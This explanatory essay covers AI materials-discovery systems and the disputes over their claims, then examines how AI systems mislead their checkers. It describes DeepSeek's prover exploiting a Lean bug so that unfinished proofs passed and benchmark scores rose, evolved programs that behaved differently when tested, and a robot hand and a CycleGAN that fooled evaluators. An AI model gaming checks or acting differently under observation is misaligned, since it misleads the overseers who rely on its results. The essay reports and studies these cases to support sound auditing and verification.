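A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes compounds that other systems have predicted. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it targets that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable in the Materials Project database, after checking them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They excluded compounds that would react with air, those already in A-Lab's collection of recipes, and those whose ingredients were hard to get.

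A recipe specifies which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. A-Lab's collection holds 33,343 recipes that software extracted from 24,304 scientific papers. One model finds known materials similar to the target and selects the ingredients used to make them, much as a chemist would, and another suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine.

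X-rays scatter off a crystal's regularly spaced atoms and produce a pattern of peaks. A neural network suggests which compounds could have produced the pattern. Another program then carries out Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

If the target makes up no more than half of the product, A-Lab plans another recipe. It records which pairs of substances react and what they form. For example, some recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ first produced two compounds that would release only 0.008 eV per atom when they reacted to form the target, so there was little energy to drive the reaction. A-Lab found ingredients that formed a different intermediate compound, which left 0.077 eV per atom to drive the reaction to the target, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

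A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and 30 percent produced their target. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 targets that the corrected paper counts as successes. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a compound's calculated stability and whether A-Lab could make it, though they tested only a narrow range of energies. Slow reactions explained most of the failures.

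| System | Candidates | After calculation | Made in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | More than 1 billion | 381,000 on the updated hull | 736 matches with other researchers' crystals |
| MatterGen, in its laboratory test | 32,768 | 75 after all filters | 1 of 4 attempted |
| A-Lab | 57 targets chosen by people | All 57 on or near the hull | 36, after a correction |

### Why disorder matters

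The disputes over all three systems involve the same chemical problem. A standard DFT calculation gives every element its own fixed places in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share places at random, which chemists call disorder.

Heat favors disorder because there are so many more ways to arrange atoms randomly than in a fixed order. If two elements share a set of places equally and at random, the advantage is kT ln 2 for each place, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 1,000 °C that is

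0.0000862 × 1,273 × 0.693 ≈ 0.076 eV.

If ordering the elements lowers the energy by less than this, the disordered version is more stable at that temperature. Zirconium and hafnium are so similar that ordering them lowers the energy very little. A DFT search can therefore list several "new" ordered compounds where a chemist would find a single disordered one, which may already be in a database.

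### The dispute over GNoME

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were new, believable and useful. They inspected the first 250 entries in GNoME's public showcase. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, had so much fluorine that some of it sat in the crystal as separate fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride contains. Many other entries assigned fixed places to rare-earth metals that would almost certainly mix.

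Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the full list and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if only 74 percent of the entries had such a match, all ten would have one just 5 percent of the time. An entry with a known structure can still be a new compound. In one case, GNoME had put a new combination of elements into a familiar structure, which impressed them.

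Their evidence from the whole list is harder to dismiss. Wrongly treating a disordered crystal as ordered makes it appear less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about 34 percent of it, all lack a center of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common symmetry types lacks a center, and it accounts for 1 percent of structures. About 11 percent of GNoME's entries contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium, that make practical use unlikely.

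Cheetham and Seshadri prefer to call the entries proposed compounds, reserving "material" for compounds that do something useful. They thought the approach was sound and expected some of the listed compounds to be genuinely new. Merchant and colleagues had themselves named disorder and the difficulty of making the crystals as open problems. Silicon Republic reported that Google DeepMind told The Register it stands by "all claims" in the paper.

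More recently, critics have called for the paper's retraction because they say many of its supposedly new crystals duplicate others, according to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 article in the chemistry magazine C&EN. The number of duplicates depends on what counts as the same crystal. In *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, Anosova counts two entries as duplicates only if their numbers are identical after rounding to a few decimal places. In *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin objects that a 2026 article on near-duplicates never defined "crystal structure".

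### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab's paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, apparently the 41 plus two that researchers had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had misidentified as its ordered targets. Leeman and colleagues also judged that software could not yet do Rietveld refinement reliably.

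Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed the word to "inorganic" in the title. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake. After refitting the X-ray patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

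In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, acknowledging earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. They still count a disordered version of a target as the target, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different material. The looser standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a powder with the right composition and basic structure, but it cannot support a claim of discovery.

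### MatterGen's compound from 1971

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, raised the same problem with TaCr₂O₆, the one MatterGen design that was synthesized. Zeni and colleagues had said that their sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites in the crystal. Chemists first reported a disordered tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure in 1971, though with equal amounts of the two metals. That earlier compound was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty.

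Juelsholt then refitted their X-ray data. The original fit assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate of how much of each metal is present. Without that assumption, the metal content came out as 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium, closer to the 1971 compound than to the one-third tantalum that MatterGen had proposed. Juelsholt cautions that this figure could also be wrong and recommends measuring the sample again.

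Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before, but these metals can mix in a continuous range of proportions, so a new ratio is easy to find. A new ratio could still matter if it had better properties, but the new sample's bulk modulus is 169 gigapascals, lower than the known compound's 181.

### Weak checks

More than 80 percent of GNoME's final candidates were stable according to DFT calculations, but that figure measures how well the networks predict DFT results, not whether those results match what will form in a furnace. More rounds of training would make the networks better at finding crystals that are stable according to DFT, including those for which the DFT result is wrong.

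X-ray patterns have a different weakness, which Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dara*. Different compounds can have nearly identical patterns, and peaks from one compound can hide those of another, so a program that stops at the first good fit may miss an equally good alternative. Their software, from a team that overlaps with A-Lab's, searches combinations of compounds and reports all the plausible ones, so that a person can choose among them or use a further measurement to tell them apart.

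According to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), the usual numerical score for a fit to an X-ray diffraction pattern can make a good fit look bad or a bad fit look good, so experts also inspect the pattern by eye. Sometimes even an expert cannot tell how the atoms are arranged. For example, iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that in one pair of aluminum compounds, the peaks that would reveal their ordering are at most 0.04 percent as intense as the strongest peak.

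The 2026 review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Such labels would have made the headline numbers for GNoME and A-Lab less contentious.

### New tests and uses

The iron and cobalt example comes from an independent test of predictions in three public databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Three of those eight were already known, and three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new by the strictest standard. Ten other targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, although for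 three of them the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered version.

Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. Checking for novelty was hard for people too. The team found earlier reports of some of its compounds only after a more thorough search. One of these compounds was in a standard crystal database, although the Materials Project labeled it theoretical.

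Three simple filters would have narrowed the 34 targets to 11, including all eight that formed. Those 11 had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the databases and passed a calculation of whether the crystal's vibrations would shake it apart. This result may overstate how well the filters work, because Di Gianluca and colleagues tested them on the same 34 samples they derived them from. A target that failed to form might also form if made by a different method.

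Results of earlier tests varied widely, according to their review. One team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family that chemists already understood well, while another made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. A third made 7 of 16, but six of the seven were not new.

So far, the predictions themselves have had the clearest practical uses. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes a laboratory where GNoME's crystals are among the references used to identify samples and a specialist checks every result. Other researchers have used MatterGen to search for forms of hafnium zirconium oxide for chips. Neither use has yet put a newly discovered material in a product.

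### What these systems know about people

GNoME and MatterGen were trained on crystal structures and calculated energies. These data reflect which compounds chemists chose to study, just as the Protein Data Bank reflects which proteins researchers chose to study, but they do not describe what anyone thinks. Training rewards agreement with the data, so it does not depend on what a person comes to believe. Predicting a crystal's energy also does not involve predicting an agent's behavior.

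Materials-discovery systems can still use facts about people if those facts are expressed as numbers. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate magnets with a low supply-chain risk, measured by an index of how concentrated each element's supply is. Almost none of the generated materials contained cobalt or gadolinium. The index depends on mines, companies and governments, but MatterGen needed only a score for each material and didn't have to model what a mining company might do.

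A-Lab comes closer to learning about human behavior, because the recipes it learned from record chemists' choices. The model that suggests ingredients is, in a limited sense, predicting what a chemist would use. It can pick up chemists' good and bad habits without representing why they have them or what they would notice in a report. A-Lab's decisions depend on X-ray results. People checked the successful fits afterward, but those checks did not influence what it did next.

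All three systems can affect later training or experiments. GNoME's discoveries became training data for its next networks, and A-Lab uses its record of reactions to choose later recipes. Errors can also carry over. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project wrongly lists a tantalum chromium oxide as experimentally verified, and MatterGen trained on data from that database. But GNoME's networks are not rewarded for influencing later networks, and A-Lab chooses recipes to make its current target.

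A-Lab plans over several steps and chooses which intermediate compounds to aim for, but it does not have open-ended agency. People set the targets, the available powders and the procedure, and A-Lab stops when it succeeds or runs out of recipes. In this respect it is closer to a chess program than to the newer laboratories directed by general-purpose models. When some of its reactions were too slow, A-Lab could not choose the obvious remedy of regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature, so researchers did this by hand and made two more of the targets.

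## How systems with no model of minds still mislead their checkers

A-Lab tried recipes for each compound until its X-ray software found enough of the target in the product. If the software mistook another compound for the target, A-Lab stopped and recorded a success. A search that ends when a checker approves will collect the checker's mistakes along with the real successes, even though nothing in A-Lab aimed to fool chemists. Training makes the effect much stronger because the system learns to produce more of whatever the checker approved.

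### Selection without a plan

Suppose a theorem prover makes 100,000 attempts at some very hard theorems. One attempt in 1,000 passes through a loophole, such as a bug that makes the checker accept an unfinished proof. Only one in 100,000 is a real proof. The checker then accepts about 100 loophole proofs and one real one, so the loophole's share is

100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 99%.

Provers learn from the proofs their checker accepts. Suppose each round of training triples the rates of both loophole proofs and real ones. After four rounds, 8.1 percent of attempts use the loophole and 0.081 percent are real proofs. The developers see the acceptance rate climb from 0.1 percent to 8.2 percent, which looks like rapid progress, but 99 percent of the accepted proofs are still worthless.

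The reward formula DeepSeek used, which compares 32 attempts at the same theorem, has the same weakness. At these invented rates, a batch of 32 has about a 3 percent chance of containing a loophole proof and about a 0.03 percent chance of containing a real one. A lone success gets an advantage of about 5.6, against −0.18 for each failure, so one accidental success can push the model strongly toward repeating it.

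If theorems are easy enough that half of all attempts are real proofs, loophole proofs make up only 0.2 percent of those accepted. Developers who test a prover on easy problems could therefore miss a fault that dominates its results on hard ones. Nothing in this calculation requires the prover to represent the checker or the people who read the results.

### A loophole in Lean

Something like this seems to have happened to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025 in 671-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. The small model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench, a benchmark of undergraduate contest problems. When both models wrote proofs without reasoning first and had 1,024 attempts per problem, the small one solved 23 problems and the large one 16. The small model also solved 13 problems that the large one had not solved in any mode.

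Ren and colleagues reported, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that the small model often used facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the large model did not. They took this for a technique that helped with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

The next day, Lean users began looking for flaws in the proofs in a thread on the community's Zulip chat site, *DeepSeek Prover V2* (2025). One user, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both of the small model's proofs printed in the paper left the hard part to a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the goal. When the search fails, the tactic lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder "sorry". InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, relaying a suspicion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense".

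Lean normally warns that a proof contains the placeholder. But DeepSeek used a version of Lean from the previous summer, in which the search tactic could suppress the warning if the proof also contained a certain kind of type mismatch. The unnecessary detour through cardinal numbers created this mismatch. Lean then reported no error and never sent the theorem to its kernel. The kernel itself was sound, as the researcher Jason Rute (2025) stressed in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary for DeepSeek's team.

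DeepSeek had used Lean's warning messages to judge proofs from its previous prover. Huajian Xin, who had worked on that prover, expected that DeepSeek did the same for the new one. If so, an unfinished proof that produced no warning would have earned the full reward in training. Xin had never seen the previous prover use the search tactic, which suggests that the new prover learned to use it in its own training. Outsiders cannot tell how often unfinished proofs earned the reward without seeing DeepSeek's training logs.

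Thomas Zhu, another participant, at first thought part of the pattern was a coincidence. After reproducing the fault, Zhu concluded that the model really had discovered "the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

Rute was puzzled that a trick that could "prove" anything turned up so rarely. Only one of the 439 MiniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published used it. The calculation above suggests this was because the models could solve most MiniF2F problems properly, whereas they had much more trouble with PutnamBench. Another participant thought that training hadn't gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant.

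In June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran the large model's 49 proofs through an independent checker, and all of them passed. But two of the problems had been translated badly into Lean, which made them much too easy, so the model's score fell to 47.

Ren and colleagues revised their paper that summer. According to the Zulip thread, they acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but wrote that the large model's outputs did not show this behavior. However, the thread also reports that the faulty MiniF2F proof disappeared from the published files and that one category in the table of the large model's results dropped from 18 solved problems to 17, so the large model had probably used the bug at least once.

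### The 2026 audits

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, came across the same trick while testing a new search method. They had Lean list the assumptions behind every proof that the usual checks had accepted, and they threw out any proof that depended on the placeholder. The results for the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench's 659 problems were:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the usual checks | Left after the audit |
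|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts without tree search raised the number of accepted proofs by five but the number of real proofs by only one. These are single runs, so small differences may be chance, and Bodla and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to their search method. Still, anyone comparing the unaudited counts would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the extra attempts.

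The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. The DeepSeek model sometimes tried the trick on two sets of physics problems, but none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suspect that it lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the required Lean code, so a prover may have to be fairly competent in a subject before it can exploit the loophole there.

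Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) report in *LeanTree* that their prover produced 12 incorrect proofs of MiniF2F problems that a popular tool for running Lean accepted, because the tool did not use the kernel to check the steps. They caught these by checking every proof again in Lean itself.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) is a larger audit that examined problem statements instead of proofs. It ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five Lean benchmarks and their many variants, and the checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for example by finding numbers for which the "theorem" is false. The totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap, and many of the other warnings may be false alarms.

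One defective problem concerned an infinite word that repeats after N letters. The translator wanted N to be the shortest such period, so the Lean statement included the assumption that no smaller number was a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting any word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof that had nothing to do with words. The revised DeepSeek paper describes its prover exploiting contradictory assumptions in what appears to be this problem.

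Better proof checking cannot fix that second kind of fault, because the proof is valid. Somebody has to repair the statement.

### Closing the loophole

Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but accounts differ on which version first included the fix. Participants in the Zulip thread saw the warning disappear only in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues count every version before 4.20.0 as affected. Bodla and Yang used version 4.15.0, and their ordinary checks still accepted the false proofs.

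Upgrading Lean fixes one bug. A more general defense is to have Lean list every axiom a proof depends on and reject any proof that uses others besides the three standard ones. In the old version, this check would have exposed the false proofs because Lean would have returned an error saying that the theorem did not exist. Rute noted that compiling the files alone would have missed them. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes a system whose developers compiled every proof in full and checked separately for the search tactic.

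A checker should also confirm that the prover has proved the original statement. One Zulip participant showed why with a file that redefines the square root of a number as the number itself and then proves that √2 = 2. The proof is valid under the new definition. SafeVerify, the tool that Tsoukalas used, rejected it because the compiled theorem did not match the one requested. The Lean community has since released a checker called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and bans some risky shortcuts.

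Ammanamanchi and colleagues want the strictest checks in the training reward as well as in the final evaluation. Strict checks slow training, but a participant in Rute's thread argued that slower training is better than trying to repair a prover after using most of the computing budget.

### Older cases

DeepSeek's prover is a language model, so its training text may have taught it something about people. Some older systems are clearer examples of misleading without a model of minds, because they were far too simple to learn anything about people.

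Joel Lehman and colleagues collected several examples of systems misleading their checkers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Charles Ofria was studying short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. He wanted to exclude mutations that sped up copying, so the system moved each mutant to a separate test environment, timed it, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying speeds in the main population began to rise. The test environment gave the programs different inputs from the main one, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs.

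Ofria made the two sets of inputs match. The programs then evolved to use random numbers to determine whether they did the things that sped up their copying. Some of them passed the test by luck and copied quickly afterward. Ofria solved the problem by measuring the programs in the main environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of short video clips as the reward. The hand sometimes learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

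Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler described a subtler case in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. They were trained to make the final photograph match the original and the map look real. The reconstructed photographs contained details, such as features on roofs, that nobody could see in the maps. The first network had learned to store these details in the map as a faint pattern, which the second could decode.

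### What deception would add

A misleading result requires only some pressure to pass a check that sometimes accepts wrong results. Strategic deception also requires the system to represent whoever it is deceiving. The robot hand made people believe something false, but it could have learned to do so from the reward alone, since its training favored movements that happened to block the view.

Ofria's programs are a harder case because they behaved differently when tested, which people often treat as a sign of situational awareness. But a program can do this with one instruction that responds to a certain input, without representing a test or an experimenter who will delete it. An evaluator who finds that an AI behaves better during tests has good reason to worry, but needs further evidence before concluding that it is scheming.

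That evidence is hard to get for the DeepSeek prover. The small model solved its 13 extra problems in the mode that writes no reasoning, so it left no written plan. Selection is enough to explain what it did, and there is no sign in the published proofs that it represented the people who would read them.

General training data can still widen the range of loopholes a prover might find. Lean is a full programming language, so a submitted proof could in principle run commands on the computer that checks it. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data would not contain examples. Alex Meiburg, another participant, replied that the underlying language model had certainly been trained on Lean code that interacts with the operating system. A prover trained only on mathematical proofs would have fewer such examples to learn from, though it could have found the search-tactic loophole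 just as easily.

### When the checker changes

Reassuringly, a cheat that arises by selection does not respond to a new checker. In 2026 the small DeepSeek model still used the trick that Lean users had publicly described a year earlier, and Bodla and Yang removed the false proofs with one extra command. A system that could model its overseers might have worked out what the new check would miss, or used the trick only when it expected nobody to look closely. Spot checks are therefore informative here, as they are for AlphaFold.

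The protection weakens if people keep training the system against the new check, as Ofria found. It also weakens if they sample enough attempts, because even a model that never changes can produce an output that exploits a second loophole, and selecting only accepted outputs will keep it.

People are also easier to fool than the Lean kernel. DeepSeek's researchers published two false proofs as examples of a new skill. Outsiders caught the error within a day because they could read the proofs. The other PutnamBench proofs were not public, and a month passed before anyone outside DeepSeek could confirm the large model's score. Many sciences have no equivalent of Lean's command for listing a proof's hidden assumptions.

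Rewarding a system for human approval complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for AI that does not model people. In the transit example, only 5 percent of bad designs from a system that did not model people looked good to the auditors. If the auditors' approval were part of the training reward, selection could raise that figure without giving the system an explicit model of them. For the argument to hold, developers would have to keep both human approval out of the reward and data about people out of the training set.

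Even then, the pressure from repeated debugging that Kumar and Garrabrant describe would remain. Suppose each flawed version has a 5 percent chance of getting past the auditors, and each revision replaces one flaw with another. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The engineers will stop at the first version that passes because they can find nothing wrong with it.

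Kumar and Garrabrant were right to consider the selection pressure from debugging weaker than that from training. DeepSeek's prover made 8,192 attempts in every step of reinforcement learning, far more than any team of engineers could review by hand. But debugging continues after training ends, and it selects for faults that people in particular tend to miss. Engineers can hold back one check until the end, but whenever they revise the system because it failed that check, the check becomes part of the debugging too.

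## The parts of research that narrow systems leave to people

People did much of the work around the systems described so far. Laboratories measured the structures that AlphaFold learned from, translators put olympiad problems into Lean, and chemists refitted A-Lab's X-ray patterns by hand. Anyone who hopes to rely on narrow systems instead of general-purpose AI still has to get this work done, and some of it is hard to do without understanding people.

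### Seven steps of a project

There is no standard way to divide up a research project. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, list nine tasks, while DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, lists eight. A rougher list of seven shows where other minds come in:

| Step | What narrow systems do | Does the rest need a model of other minds? |
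|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Very little | Sometimes, to judge what others will find useful |
| Specifying it | Little | Somewhat, to work out what a person meant |
| Gathering data | Some routine measurements | Not for crystals, but often for human subjects |
| Generating candidates | Most of it, where data are plentiful | No |
| Testing them | All of it for formal proofs, some of it elsewhere | Not for a catalyst, but often for a medicine |
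| Interpreting results | Fitting patterns and estimating confidence | Rarely, outside the sciences about people |
| Persuading others | Almost nothing | Yes |

Testing a catalyst is the clearest case of research that needs no model of other minds. A chemist puts the catalyst in a reactor and measures how much product comes out each hour, and the result doesn't depend on what anybody expects. DeBardeleben notes that experimenters still have to judge whether an instrument is behaving normally and whether a specimen is representative. But those judgments take knowledge of instruments and specimens, which a robot could have without modeling anyone's mind.

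It is less clear whether a narrow system can choose a research question without modeling other minds. A program can rank experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, but this ranking ignores whether anyone needs the answer. Designers can sometimes supply this information as a number, as MatterGen's users did with supply-chain risk, but someone must first decide which numbers matter. Predicting whether chemists will give up a familiar method for a faster but messier one requires some understanding of what chemists want. Deceiving them would require much more, because a deceiver must also predict what they will fail to notice.

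Of the research tasks that narrow systems leave to people, persuasion comes closest to deception. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the problem of AI agents planning grant applications around a funder's criteria and recent winners. An agent that does this well has learned what a panel approves of, which may have little to do with whether the science is good. Britain's Medical Research Council recently brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. A scientist who uses AlphaFold still has to write the application and win over the panel.

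### What one fast step can save

Suppose a narrow system makes one step instantaneous, and that step used to take 30 percent of a project's time. The other 70 percent takes as long as before, so the whole project goes

1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

times faster. More generally, if a step takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to computer hardware design, using made-up numbers. If writing a design takes 20 percent of a project's time, a generator that is 20 times faster speeds up the whole project 1.235 times. An infinitely fast generator would raise that only to 1.25 times, so further improvements in the generator's speed would barely help.

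The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that money saved on one step isn't spent on the others. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead models a research budget in which savings from one task can go to other tasks. In the version of the model that Jones considers typical of most fields, making the work that takes up 30 percent of the budget infinitely productive would speed up progress by 1 / 0.7², or about 2.04 times. One factor of 1 / 0.7 comes from removing the delay and the other from spending the money elsewhere. This speedup is larger than the formula's 1.43, but it depends on whether money can speed up the remaining work. For example, extra funding can pay for more cell cultures but can't make them grow faster.

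Jones also calculates how fast research could progress if machines were infinitely good at everything they did. If they took over a quarter of the research tasks that people now do, progress would be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it would be at most 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require them to take over about half. The calculation assumes that machines currently account for a third of research spending, and the limits depend heavily on how well one task can make up for another.

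These results count against relying on a few narrow systems, which tend to be extremely good at one task and useless at the rest. For example, a computer can quickly invert a matrix that Jones estimates would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced millions of times faster. Supporters of narrow AI would need a large collection of systems that covered most of the work.

### Waiting for the experiment

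In July 2026, Google DeepMind published an account of AI in science based on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. The company argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive. In one of its examples, microbiologist José Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist, the company's research agent, proposed the same unpublished explanation within two days. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's choices helped in tests on human liver cells, but neither of Peltz's did.

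These success stories come from the product's own developer, and they don't show how often its ideas fail. But narrow systems do add to a real backlog in testing. A-Lab tried 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 compounds on GNoME's list. More automated laboratories would help, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that they are expensive and suit only some fields.

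Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing and took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months for the usual methods. Its developers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. From their review of the literature, Hebenstreit and colleagues concluded that future general-purpose AI might speed up physical tasks by as much as 25 times and mental tasks by as much as 100. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that designing and running experiments would speed up so much. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

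DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority to act on a result, which has to come from an institution that can answer for the decision. This responds to the objection that AI that reasons very well should also make choosing and checking ideas easier, since both involve reasoning.

Discoveries can come quickly in fields that can test ideas on a computer. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks of certain kinds, with 126 entries. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in 2026 by October 7, spread over 80 of the entries. This burst came as AI-assisted search spread, but the table's history is incomplete and the count does not prove that AI was responsible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates,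 depending on how well they can remove the bottleneck in checking.

Even when results can be checked quickly, mathematicians still need time to understand them. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

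A bottleneck in furnaces and cell cultures is fairly good news for developers who want to avoid modeling people. A general-purpose model's knowledge of people won't make a crystal form sooner, so a system without that knowledge is at little disadvantage at this step. Drug development is different because the final tests involve patients.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in many more patients.

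AI-designed drugs have succeeded more often than other drugs in Phase 1 trials and about as often in Phase 2. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares drug programs at smaller companies. Over the latest three-year period, 75 percent of the programs that used AI succeeded in Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for similar programs without it. The Phase 2 success rates were about equal, and too few programs have gone through Phase 3 to compare. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, with success rates of 80 to 90 percent in Phase 1 and about 40 percent in Phase 2. The usual rates, by its figures, are about 50 and 40 percent.

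With those figures, 20 of every 100 ordinary drugs would pass both phases (100 × 0.5 × 0.4), compared with 34 AI-discovered ones if 85 percent pass Phase 1. But the size of this advantage depends on the Phase 1 rate used for ordinary drugs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figure of about 70 percent. At that rate, 28 ordinary drugs would pass both phases, and the advantage would shrink from 14 drugs to 6. Both analyses of AI drugs also cover few programs, and Roland reports that success rates across the industry have not changed.

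A plausible explanation for the pattern is that AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should do. The largest group of programs in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known biological target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach its target. But reaching the target helps patients only if somebody chose the right one earlier, and a bad choice becomes apparent in Phase 2. Neither analysis tests this explanation directly.

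As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis treatment. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the agency should decide in mid-March 2027. Approval may not be strong evidence about AI, because the drug's discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether the drug counts as AI-discovered. It would still be a success for methods that work mainly with molecules.

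Clinical trials are not getting faster. Drug development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, and Roland says enrolling patients is a major reason. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could help by searching health records for suitable patients. A program can do this by matching diagnoses to a trial's criteria, without modeling anyone's thoughts. A nurse who asks a frightened patient to join still has to understand what the patient is afraid of.

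### Which questions scientists ask

Narrow systems need data, so they may draw scientists toward subjects that already have plenty. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of the space different batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less than batches of papers that did not.

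The difference is small, but it appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. The amount of available data seemed to be a major cause, while funding and a topic's earlier impact mattered little. Individual scientists have good reason to choose topics with plenty of data, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues caution that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, also found AI-based research more concentrated in a few topics, as well as more likely to be retracted.

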